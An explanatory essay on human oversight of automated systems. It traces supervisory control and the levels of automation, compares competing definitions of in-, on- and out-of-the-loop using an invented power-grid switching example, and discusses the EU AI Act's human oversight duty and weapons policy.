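# Human-autonomy teaming, the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop oversight models, and legal duties of human oversight

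## Sharing control with a machine: the basic ideas

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more largely self-directed machine agents that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Flight crews with modern autopilots come close to this, as do train dispatchers whose software reroutes traffic after a breakdown. Psychologists and engineers have studied such arrangements for decades, in settings including aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. Lawmakers, whose interest is narrower, want a person to be able to catch and correct the machine's mistakes.

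Much of the discussion of human oversight uses three labels. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect unless a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can stop or change what it does. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop or change an individual action before it takes effect. Other writers define these labels differently, but these definitions are enough to start with.

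### Automation and autonomy

Automation means handing a machine all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's level of autonomy as its degree of independence in performing functions without human intervention. Both are matters of degree, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. A washing machine is highly automated and, once running, fairly autonomous within its narrow task. A chess program that suggests moves to a person at the board does nearly all the thinking but has little autonomy, because only the person can move the pieces.

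Most tasks involve gathering information, making sense of it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can take over any of these while a person keeps the rest. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar breakdown to describe three ways of working in power grids, railways and air traffic control. In AI-assisted full human control, software may gather and interpret the data and even narrow the options, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, the person and the system can both observe, decide and act, so each needs up-to-date information on who is doing what. Under full AI-based control, the person combines self-contained routines to complete a task and ideally never has to deal with their inner workings. Even in this mode, if something breaks, the system must be able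 to drop back to a lower level of automation at which a person can take detailed control. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, some of whom work for the grid companies TenneT and RTE, reject the idea that one division of work suits every setting.

The phrase "full human control" can be misleading. Someone who triggers an action that a machine found, analysed and ranked controls the action, but may have contributed almost nothing to the decision.

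Engineers also speak of supervisory control, in which a machine acts by itself for limited periods and a person sets its goals, watches it, and steps in or reprograms it from time to time. Much of what is now called AI oversight is a form of supervisory control.

### Operating a system and overseeing it

An operator does a job with the machine's help, while an overseer is assigned to monitor the machine and intervene to reduce its risks. Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from psychology, law, computing and related fields, separate a task layer, where the work is done, from an oversight layer around it. One of their examples is a hospital tool that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The emergency doctor who reads a scan with the tool's flags on the screen is an operator. The senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and the safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the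 tool's accuracy are overseers.

The same person can be both operator and overseer. A radiologist who uses the tool, notices a false alarm and overrides it has done both jobs. Combining the roles is convenient for the hospital but awkward for a radiologist with a queue of scans to get through. Gaube and colleagues include productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the machine's output among the things that undermine oversight.

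Their definition of oversight is fairly demanding. Oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to choose the people, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to spot an error doesn't count. It must include both monitoring and intervening. It is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person's presence alone is not enough. Badly designed oversight can even make things worse, because it may leave someone responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so, while everybody else believes that a human is in control.

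Oversight can happen in real time or more slowly, after results have accumulated. A doctor who corrects a wrong report before anyone acts on it is overseeing in real time. A system designer may instead review weeks of results, find a drift and retrain the model, which protects later patients rather than the current one.

### Situation awareness

People need to know what is going on before they can intervene sensibly. Researchers call this situation awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes a three-level model by the American engineer Mica Endsley as the most widely adopted. The first level, perception, is noticing the relevant facts. The second, comprehension, is understanding what they mean together, and the third, projection, is anticipating what comes next.

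A woman heating milk on a stove sees small bubbles round the edge of the pan and a skin lifting in the middle (perception). She realises that the milk is close to boiling and that the burner is still on high (comprehension). She expects the milk to boil over within seconds unless she turns down the heat (projection), so she does. Each level depends on the one below it, so if she had been looking out of the window, she would have had nothing to interpret. But the lower levels do not guarantee the upper ones, since a small child could see the same bubbles and have no idea what is about to happen.

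### An electricity control room

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators towards local networks. Human operators in a control centre monitor it continuously and intervene when necessary. Every line has a thermal limit, and engineers express the load on a line as a ratio to that limit, ρ (the Greek letter rho). At ρ = 1 the line is full. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that a lasting overload may cause a line to disconnect. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. Leyli-abadi and colleagues warn that congestion on a line can set off a cascade of failures that ends in a large-scale blackout.

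Operators' two main remedies are to change how much power particular generators feed in and to change the shape of the network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to change the shape: disconnecting or reconnecting a line by remote control, and splitting a busbar (the shared conductor at which lines meet inside a substation). Because the physics of the network determines where electricity flows, changing the network's shape redirects the flow, at negligible cost. Even small test networks have a large number of possible combinations, so there is interest in software that can search through them.

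One such tool, GridOptions, is already used in the control room of a transmission company. It offers operators several plans for preventing congestion up to 24 hours ahead, with the advantages and drawbacks of each laid out for comparison. The operators carry out the plan themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to be proven reliable before anyone tries a mode in which the machine does more.

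This example and its figures are invented. Software in a control room tracks the load on every line and proposes switching actions to relieve overloaded ones. Line A, which has a limit of 500 megawatts, is carrying 520, so its ratio of load to limit (ρ) is 1.04. The software proposes disconnecting Line B, which feeds the substation where Line A begins. It calculates that this would reduce the flow on Line A to 430 megawatts (ρ = 0.86) and increase the flow on Line C, part of a longer route, from 300 to 380 megawatts, against a limit of 400 (ρ = 0.95). On the screen, the proposal appears to relieve the overload without causing another.

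That afternoon, however, a maintenance crew found a damaged section on Line C, and the grid company lowered the line's limit to 360 megawatts until the section is repaired. The new limit is in the shift log, but nobody has entered it into the software. With 380 megawatts on it, Line C would really be at ρ = 1.06. The switching would move the overload from one line to another and make it slightly worse.

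For the operator on shift, perception means seeing both the proposal and the note about Line C. Comprehension means connecting the two, and projection means foreseeing the new overload. Her chance of foreseeing it depends partly on which of three versions of the software the company has installed.

In the approval version, the operator must approve each action, so Line B stays connected until she does. A step where the system waits for a human's consent is called an approval gate. Waiting protects Line C, but Line A remains overloaded while she hesitates or looks things up.

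In the veto version, her silence allows the action instead of preventing it. The system announces that it will disconnect Line B and does so after 60 seconds unless she vetoes the action. During that minute, called the veto window, she has to notice the announcement, remember or find the note about Line C, and decide. If she is on the telephone about a fault elsewhere and doesn't respond in time, the system disconnects Line B.

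In the log version, the system immediately disconnects Line B on its own and records the action. The operator reads the record later, perhaps at the end of the hour. She can still reconnect Line B and have someone correct the limit so that tomorrow's switching is better. This oversight may be useful, but it comes too late to keep the extra load off Line C this evening.

By the definitions given earlier, the human is in the loop in the approval version, on the loop in the veto version, and out of the loop in the log version. The operator, the software and the mistake are the same in all three. The screen can be the same too, which is one reason not to infer too much from the label.

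### A legal duty of human oversight

Without a legal duty of human oversight, the grid company would choose among the three models based on cost, speed and safety. Such a duty limits that choice by requiring an organisation to make sure that people can monitor a system and intervene in it, whether or not the organisation thinks this is worth the money. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes such a duty. It requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

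The Act divides its obligations between the provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the provider is the firm that sells the switching software and the deployer is the grid company. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the deployer must assign competent human oversight, so the grid company could not meet this duty by assigning someone who lacked the necessary competence.

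Whether the switching software counts as high-risk depends on three conditions that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set for infrastructure. First, the provider must intend the system as a safety component, meaning one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of injury or physical damage. Second, the system must serve the management and operation of a listed sector, such as electricity supply. Third, the company using the system must be one that a member state has designated as a critical entity under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services.

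Software that keeps lines from overloading seems to fit the first condition, but one of the European Commission's examples supports that reading and another counts against it. The high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. The example that is not high-risk is a tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage and leaves the operator to switch loads, in part because the tool does not act by itself. The approval version falls between these two examples. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup system protects the infrastructure directly, and a grid company could cite relays that automatically trip an overloaded line as such a backup.

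The example therefore has to assume that the software is a safety component and the grid company is a critical entity, so the system is high-risk under the Act in all three versions.

The draft supports treating the three alike. According to the European Commission, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding an approval button. However, the Commission accepts that the degree of human involvement may help to show that a system performs only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, which can exempt it. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says this exemption will probably be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than supportive work. The briefing says the obligations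 for such systems apply from 2 December 2027.

So the grid company owes human oversight whichever version it installs. The remaining questions are what the operator can know and do about Line B in each version, and whether any of the three versions meets a legal duty that is not defined in terms of any of them.

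## From remote manipulators to human-autonomy teams: where the levels came from

Supervisory control and the levels of automation are older than human-autonomy teaming. They came out of research on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Nuclear laboratories needed them first, because nobody could safely handle radioactive material directly. By the 1960s, engineers also hoped to use them on the sea floor and on other planets.

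### Delay and delegation

A person who operates a mechanical arm in the next room can watch it move and correct it as it goes. This method fails if the arm is on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to get there and the picture takes as long to come back, so the operator sees where the arm was about 1.3 seconds earlier. If she keeps steering until the picture shows the arm at its target, the arm will already have gone past it.

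Two mechanical engineers at MIT, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, measured how delay affects remote manipulation. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they reported that they could sometimes predict how long a simple task would take with a delay from measurements that did not involve delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell found that most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to, which he called "move-and-wait". They made a movement, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next movement.

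Move-and-wait is effective, but each pause lasts a full round trip of the signal. For a job of 20 movements, the waiting adds a little under a minute on the Moon and at least two hours on Mars, where the round trip takes at least six minutes. The signal can't be sped up, so saving time requires fewer pauses, and for that the arm has to make some decisions itself. An arm with touch sensors and a small computer can close its fingers until it detects a block and then lift, without waiting for further commands. The person still decides which block to lift and where to put it.

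McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the idea with a simulated arm. Two subjects sat at a screen and used two knobs to make a pair of fingers pick up a block and put it in a hole. They could do everything by hand or switch on automatic routines that grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. They did the task repeatedly, both with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds.

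With the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third. The first subject went from 24.2 commands per run to 16.4, and the second from 30.3 to 20.5. But the routines did not reliably save time. The first subject was slower with them (286 seconds, against 230 without) and the second was about as fast (207 against 210), although he had needed 260 seconds in an earlier set of manual runs. With no delay, the routines made the job roughly 50 percent slower, which irritated both subjects.

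Two people are too few to draw conclusions about speed, but both found the routines very useful with the long delay and said that the task became much easier. Operators were now monitoring instead of steering while a routine ran, and there was some anecdotal evidence that they wanted an occasional picture to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended. McCandlish also saw some evidence that people were more careless when they used the routines, though the difference in errors was not statistically significant.

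Distance is only one reason to delegate control to a machine. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, give the example of a nuclear power plant. In an extreme emergency, an electronic system inserts the control rods, and the operators take the follow-up actions and deal with less threatening failures. A power plant has no long signal delay, so the electronic system presumably acts first because people would respond too slowly.

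### What a supervisor does

In 1978 Sheridan's laboratory at MIT formally defined supervisory control for a device with sensors, moving parts and a computer. Under this definition, the device makes its own decisions only for short periods and under restricted conditions.

The limit on conditions is easier to forget than the limit on time. In the invented control room, the switching software was operating outside its proper conditions as soon as the maintenance crew lowered the limit on Line C, but it kept running in the same way and nothing on the screen changed.

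To test the idea, the laboratory also built a manipulator called SUPERMAN, which Brooks and Sheridan describe in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The person handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. One sample program took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut once and pressed a button to record the position. Further buttons told the arm to grip, make a half turn and pull. The operator also decided in advance how the machine would check whether the job was done. If the pull met more than a set amount of force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned again. Otherwise the job was done.

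To take back control, the operator pulled on the control stick or pressed a stop button. Using the stick was harder in one mode, where the remote arm copied the position of a master arm in the operator's hand. After the machine had been working alone, the two arms were in different positions, and the system had to resolve the mismatch before the operator could steer. A person who takes over from a machine often has a similar mismatch between the situation and her understanding of it, because the situation has changed while the machine was in control.

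In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. A stop button helps only with intervening, but the control room involves all six. The grid company plans when it decides how to deal with overloads, and programs when it enters the limits into the software. The operator monitors the screen, diagnoses when she connects the note about Line C with the proposal to disconnect Line B, and intervenes when she refuses the proposal. The company learns if it then changes how it enters new limits.

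Sheridan and Hennessy list five functions, leaving out diagnosing, but add that the functions run at different speeds. A supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments at very short intervals, intervenes and gives new instructions less often, and uses what she has learned to make new plans over much longer periods. An organisation can therefore be good at the slow functions and bad at the fast ones, or the reverse. With the log version of the switching software, the operator can perform only the slow functions.

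The term comes from an analogy with a boss and her staff. She gives general directions, and her staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for her. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a person supervising a computer always sees and acts through it. She may not be able to tell whether it is responding to events as they happen or just working through a fixed sequence. They also argue that summaries are unavoidable because a complex system produces more information than one person can take in. The supervisor therefore depends on whoever decided what the summaries should contain.

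### Ten levels for one decision

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) condensed them into the familiar short list, which is given below in slightly simpler words.

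| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, and then always informs the human |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
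| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human makes every decision and takes every action |

The three versions of the switching software fit the list fairly well. The approval version is at level 5 and the veto version at level 6. The log version is at level 8, because the operator finds out what happened only when she opens the record. It would be at level 7 if the software sent her a message after every action.

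Between level 5 and level 6, the operator's silence changes from blocking the switching to permitting it, although the step looks no bigger than the others on the list.

The original was more careful than the short list, which describes only what the computer does. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original and found a three-page table with separate columns for what the human and the computer do, and arrows showing how the steps depend on each other. The table's title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one decision to disconnect one line, but later writers applied them to whole systems and jobs. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

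The wording of level 6 changed too. In the excerpt from the original that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the short list, the human has "a restricted time to veto". These could describe very different systems, because sixty seconds is a restricted time but may not be plenty for someone who has to find a note in a shift log.

### Four stages

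Parasuraman and colleagues let a designer set a separate level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. They did so because a single level cannot describe a system that automates some parts of a task heavily and others hardly at all.

The ten levels are a scale for the choosing stage and suit the other three less well. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces the short list under its title from 2000, "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". It makes little sense to ask whether a sensor gives the human time to veto, and "low" and "high" are usually precise enough for the other stages.

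The control-room examples can go on this grid, together with GridOptions, the real planning tool that offers operators several plans and leaves them to carry one out. The placements are approximate.

| Stage | GridOptions | Approval version | Veto version | Log version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High | High | High |
| Choosing | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 8 |
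| Acting | Operator | Software, after consent | Software, unless vetoed | Software |

The three invented versions are identical in the first two rows, and the mistake about Line C, an out-of-date limit, is in the first. If a company worried about this kind of mistake switched from the log version to the approval version, it would move the choosing stage down three levels but leave the faulty stage unchanged. The operator would get a useful chance to catch the error, but the software would keep making it.

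Even the "High" rating in the first row covers a manual step. The software collects the load on each line automatically, but a person has to type in the limits. A finer grid would split the row into an automated half and a manual half, and the error came in through the manual one. Rows could be divided like this many more times, and the grid has no rule for when to stop.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the grid to help people decide what to automate, and how far. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and that it can add new coordination work. A designer using the model picks a level for each stage, then considers the likely effects on the people involved: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skills. After that, the designer considers questions such as how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could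 do.

Endsley and David Kaber had published a similar scheme a year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). It also has four functions, but divides the task differently, into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option, and implementing it. The scheme can assign each function to the human, the computer or both. Separating the generation of options from the selection matters for oversight because an overseer can't select an option she hasn't been shown.

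They tried the scheme on 30 people in a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Automating the implementation helped performance most when everything worked, but it made recovery worse after a failure. More surprisingly, the person and the computer performed significantly worse when they generated options together than when either did it alone. This is only one experiment with one task, but it is a reason not to assume that a person and a machine will do better together on every part of a job.

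### The argument over levels

Johnson and colleagues think levels are a poor basis for designing systems in which people and machines work closely together, partly because the word "autonomy" covers two things. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover had little of because NASA's engineers kept it under tight control. A machine that can do an entire job but acts only on request is high on the first measure and low on the second, so a rating in the middle of a ten-point scale doesn't describe either one accurately.

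How autonomous a machine seems also depends on how one defines its task. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Some of the cars that failed could still follow a road without traffic, and would have counted as fully autonomous if that had been the whole task. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough, so calling a system "fully autonomous" is not very informative unless the task is specified.

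Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels are in the right order. The scale ranks offering options below choosing among them, but a machine that filters the options may have more power than the human who chooses, if the human has no other way of finding out what the options are. This seems to me the most serious objection for oversight, and it applies to real tools. An operator who picks one of four plans has more freedom than one who approves a single plan, unless the software has already discarded the best one.

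The list also divides work into a sequence of separate steps, whereas people in a team mostly work at the same time. Level 6 requires the human to watch while the computer prepares to act and to be able to stop it. Yet Johnson and colleagues noticed that the original table includes functions such as approving and starting an action, but none for stopping one. They suspect that thinking in levels caused the omission.

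Johnson and colleagues' last complaint is that a designer learns nothing about what to build from knowing that a system is at level 6, and can only build it, build something else and compare the two. They propose starting from interdependence instead. For each step, the designer writes down what the human and the computer need from each other. Some of these needs are hard constraints, such as an approval, without which the step cannot happen. Others are soft, such as a warning or a progress report, which help the work but are not required.

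In their worked example, the computer needs "constraints on activity" from the human, among other things. The new limit on Line C is one such constraint. A designer filling in this kind of table for the switching software would have had to ask how a lowered limit reaches the software, and would have found that somebody has to remember to type it in. The ten levels don't prompt that question. But the method works only if the designer thinks of the right needs, and a table for a whole control room would be enormous.

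Levels of automation also have defenders. The debate peaked in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a critical article by Kaber, who had helped create the 1999 scheme. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism. They wanted researchers to spend less time on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems that designers of real systems face. They also accepted that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems do.

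Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the model he had helped to write. He argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of it could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The title of Endsley's reply, which her company SA Technologies dates to 2018, is also its conclusion, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. In her slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, she presents the level as one of several design choices, made separately for functions such as guidance and targeting.

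The two sides agree more than they seem to. When a designer sets a separate level for each function, the system has no single level, which is much of what the critics wanted people to admit. The two sides still disagree about whether levels predict how well people will perform, and experiments have to settle that. The levels are still useful as vocabulary. "Level 6" is a quick way to say that the software will act unless someone objects, as long as nobody takes it as a description of the whole control room.

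### From supervised machines to teammates

Research on human-autonomy teaming starts from the interdependence that Johnson and colleagues thought the levels neglected. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes its definition from an earlier review by O'Neill and colleagues. In a human-autonomy team, people and autonomous agents must depend on each other, have distinct roles and work toward shared goals, and the agents must interact independently with other team members. A spreadsheet does not qualify as a teammate, however much its user relies on it, because it has no role of its own.

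Chen and colleagues rate human-autonomy teaming high on collaboration, autonomy and human involvement. The ten levels cannot represent this combination, because on that scale the human's part shrinks as the computer's grows. But both can grow together. If the switching software could show the operator what would happen on every line under each possible action, it would do more than before and she would have more control over the result.

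Good teams also need a shared mental model, which Chen and colleagues divide into a task model (goals and procedures) and a team model (roles and what members expect of one another). The operator and the switching software share neither very well. They have different limits for Line C, and she may assume that the software already accounts for the maintenance work when it will do so only if she enters the change.

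Evidence on how such teams perform is limited, despite the enthusiasm for them. According to Chen and colleagues, the review by O'Neill and colleagues covered 76 studies, most of them from laboratories and of limited use for judging real workplaces. Laboratory teams typically work on a short task with a clear goal, whereas control-room operators use the same software for years, long enough to learn how it behaves and to stop checking it.

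It is also debatable whether a supervised machine is a teammate. Chen and colleagues write that machines must act as teammates, not merely as tools. The older idea of supervisory control suggests something more like a subordinate. Sheridan and Hennessy place two parts of a system at different levels of a hierarchy if control passes between them in only one direction. Johnson and colleagues expect a more equal relationship, in which all members accept an obligation to coordinate and give up some independence for the sake of the group.

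Rank alone can't decide whether the operator and the software are a team, because human teams have leaders too. Interdependence is a better test, and its result differs across the three versions of the switching software. In the approval version, the software cannot act without the operator, and she relies on it to search through more combinations than she could. In the log version, the software can finish the job without her. It depends on her only over days or weeks, when she corrects its limits. Calling that arrangement a team seems generous, even though the software and the person are the same.

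The more important problem for human oversight is that the qualities of a good teammate can make someone a worse overseer. Teammates save time by relying on each other. Sheridan and Hennessy write that an operator who doesn't trust the automation spends extra time checking what it does, and beyond a certain point would rather do the job herself. Much of that checking is waste from the team's point of view, but it is part of an overseer's job.

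People don't always get the balance right by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy note that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to her, which may not match how trustworthy it is. They cite a 1982 study in which some relatively inexperienced operators chose to hand a task to a computer even though they had evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. A polished and talkative machine teammate could easily make this over-reliance worse.

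An overseer therefore needs some independence from the machine. She needs the authority to refuse, time to think, and at least one source of information that does not pass through the system she is checking. In the control room, that source is the shift log, and without it she would have no chance of noticing that the software is wrong about Line C.

The obvious fix is to connect the shift log to the software, so that new limits reach it automatically. This would make the pair a better team, and it would have prevented this mistake. But if the operator then stopped reading the log and relied on the limits on her screen, she could not tell if someone had typed the wrong limit into the log, or if the connection had failed and the software was still using the old limit. The grid company can have both the connection and the independent check only if it pays someone to keep reading the log, even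 though the software reads it too.

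## Three definitions of in, on and out of the loop

The veto version of the switching software disconnects Line B after 60 seconds unless the operator objects. Suppose she is on the telephone and has not looked at the screen. Most writers on weapons would say she is on the loop, because she can stop the action. Automated driving researchers might say she is out of the loop, because she isn't watching. A 2019 definition from an EU expert group seems to put her in the loop.

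The three definitions can all be correct because they use different criteria. The definition in writing on weapons is based on a person's authority, and the one in driving research is based on what the person is paying attention to. A more recent proposal uses the person's causal role, meaning whether the system could have produced its output without them.

### Authority

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, divides robotic weapons into three classes. In-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". On-the-loop weapons can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Out-of-the-loop weapons can do so "without any human input or interaction".

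The two organisations wanted to ban what they called fully autonomous weapons. The term covered every out-of-the-loop weapon, and any on-the-loop weapon with supervision so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. Otherwise a government could avoid the ban by adding a stop button that operators had no time to use. But this definition makes the classification depend on the quality of supervision as well as on who has authority.

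The Pentagon issued its own categories in the same month, in Directive 3000.09. The current version is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, semi-autonomous roughly matches "in the loop", and a category called operator-supervised is the closest match for "on the loop".

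Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out that the match is imperfect, because the Pentagon treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. For example, a ship's gun might fire at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches with a stop button. The Pentagon would call this gun autonomous, but Human Rights Watch would call it fully autonomous only if the sailor's supervision was too limited to count.

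None of these Pentagon categories uses the word "loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a nonexistent US requirement for a human in the loop.

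The phrase has since appeared in US targeting doctrine with yet another meaning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a revision approved in April 2026 that describes "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". In the approval version of the switching software, the operator consents to an action the software proposes rather than initiating it, so she is in the loop under Human Rights Watch's definition but not clearly under the doctrine's.

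Authority also depends on how people use a machine. Just Security's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. A change of orders could move the operator between the two roles without changing the drone.

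The Pentagon's categories may change soon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the president told the department in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive.

### Attention

*The "Out-of-the-Loop" Concept in Automated Driving* (Natasha Merat and colleagues, 2019) classifies a driver by whether she is in physical control of the vehicle and whether she is monitoring the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even if she is in physical control.

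Under this definition, someone who steers by hand while reading a text message is out of the loop, even in a car with no automation. The label describes a person at a particular moment, so it can change when she looks up from her phone, even though the car hasn't changed.

The definition leaves out authority over the vehicle. Under a literal reading, a passenger who watches the road intently from the back of a driverless taxi is on the loop, even though she can't stop it. This objection is slightly unfair, because Merat and colleagues were writing about drivers, who can normally take over.

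The definition is harder to apply to a control room, where nobody steers electricity by hand. The nearest thing to physical control is probably carrying out the switching. In the approval version the software does the switching, so an operator who studies every proposal carefully is only on the loop, even though nothing is switched without her approval.

### Causal role

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think that the words "in" and "on" obscure more than they reveal, and instead define the terms by what would happen without the human. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce an output without her contribution. She is on the loop if and only if the process produces outputs by default, but she could intervene to prevent, modify or override an output, or the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to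 a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

A person in the loop is necessary for every output, while a person on the loop is necessary only for the outputs she changes. If the operator vetoes the switching of Line B, for example, her veto is part of the reason the line stays connected.

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways of being on the loop:

- Synchronous correction: a person monitors the system in real time and can intervene immediately.
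- Asynchronous correction: a person reviews the system periodically, for example in daily logs, and changes how it will behave in future.
- Anticipatory correction: a person sets limits before the system operates, and can revise them after seeing how it behaves.

A review can be slow and still be synchronous. What matters is whether the person can intervene before the output in question takes effect.

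The veto version allows synchronous correction, and the log version allows asynchronous correction. For anticipatory correction, the grid company could forbid the software from taking any action that would load a line above 90 percent of its limit. The software calculated that disconnecting Line B would load Line C to 95 percent, so this rule would have blocked the action even though nobody had told the software about the damage. The rule would also have left Line A overloaded until someone found another remedy.

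The drawback is that "on the loop" becomes very broad. The operator in the log version cannot stop an action before it happens, so most people would call her out of the loop. Baum and Laux put her on the loop because she can change the process afterwards. By that standard, almost any system that somebody reviews and can adjust has a human on the loop, so the label means little unless the kind of correction is also specified.

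### The EU expert group, and the ten levels

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI described three models in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). With a human in the loop, people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. With a human in command, people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

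The group's definition of "in the loop" requires only that someone can intervene. The operator with a veto can intervene in every decision, so she appears to qualify, although the software can act without her. "In command" describes the grid company's managers better than its operators. It doesn't correspond to any of the ten levels of automation, because managers can decide to stop using a system at any level.

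The table applies each definition to the ten levels. Baum and Laux themselves place the break between levels 5 and 6. Most of the other placements are interpretations, and the weapon categories fit the levels only loosely.

| Level | Authority | Pentagon category | Causal role | EU expert group | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the human does everything | In | Not covered if guided by hand | In | No AI system to oversee | In if monitoring, otherwise out |
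| 2–4: the computer offers options or a suggestion | In | Semi-autonomous | In | In | In if monitoring, otherwise out |
| 5: the computer acts if the human approves | In | Semi-autonomous | In | In | On if monitoring, otherwise out |
| *Break between 5 and 6* | *Changes* | *Changes* | *Changes* | *No change* | *No change* |
| 6: the computer acts unless the human vetoes | On | Operator-supervised autonomous | On (synchronous) | In | On if monitoring, otherwise out |
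| 7–9: the computer acts, and may inform the human | Out | Autonomous | On (asynchronous) if someone reviews and corrects | On if people monitor it and can change the design | On if monitoring, otherwise out |
| 10: the computer acts, ignoring the human | Out | Autonomous | On (anticipatory) if someone can revise its limits | On only if people can monitor it some other way | On if monitoring, otherwise out |

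Definitions by authority and by causal role both change the human's label between levels 5 and 6. From level 7 onwards they differ, because one applies "on the loop" only to people who can override an action, while the other also applies it to people who can only correct later actions.

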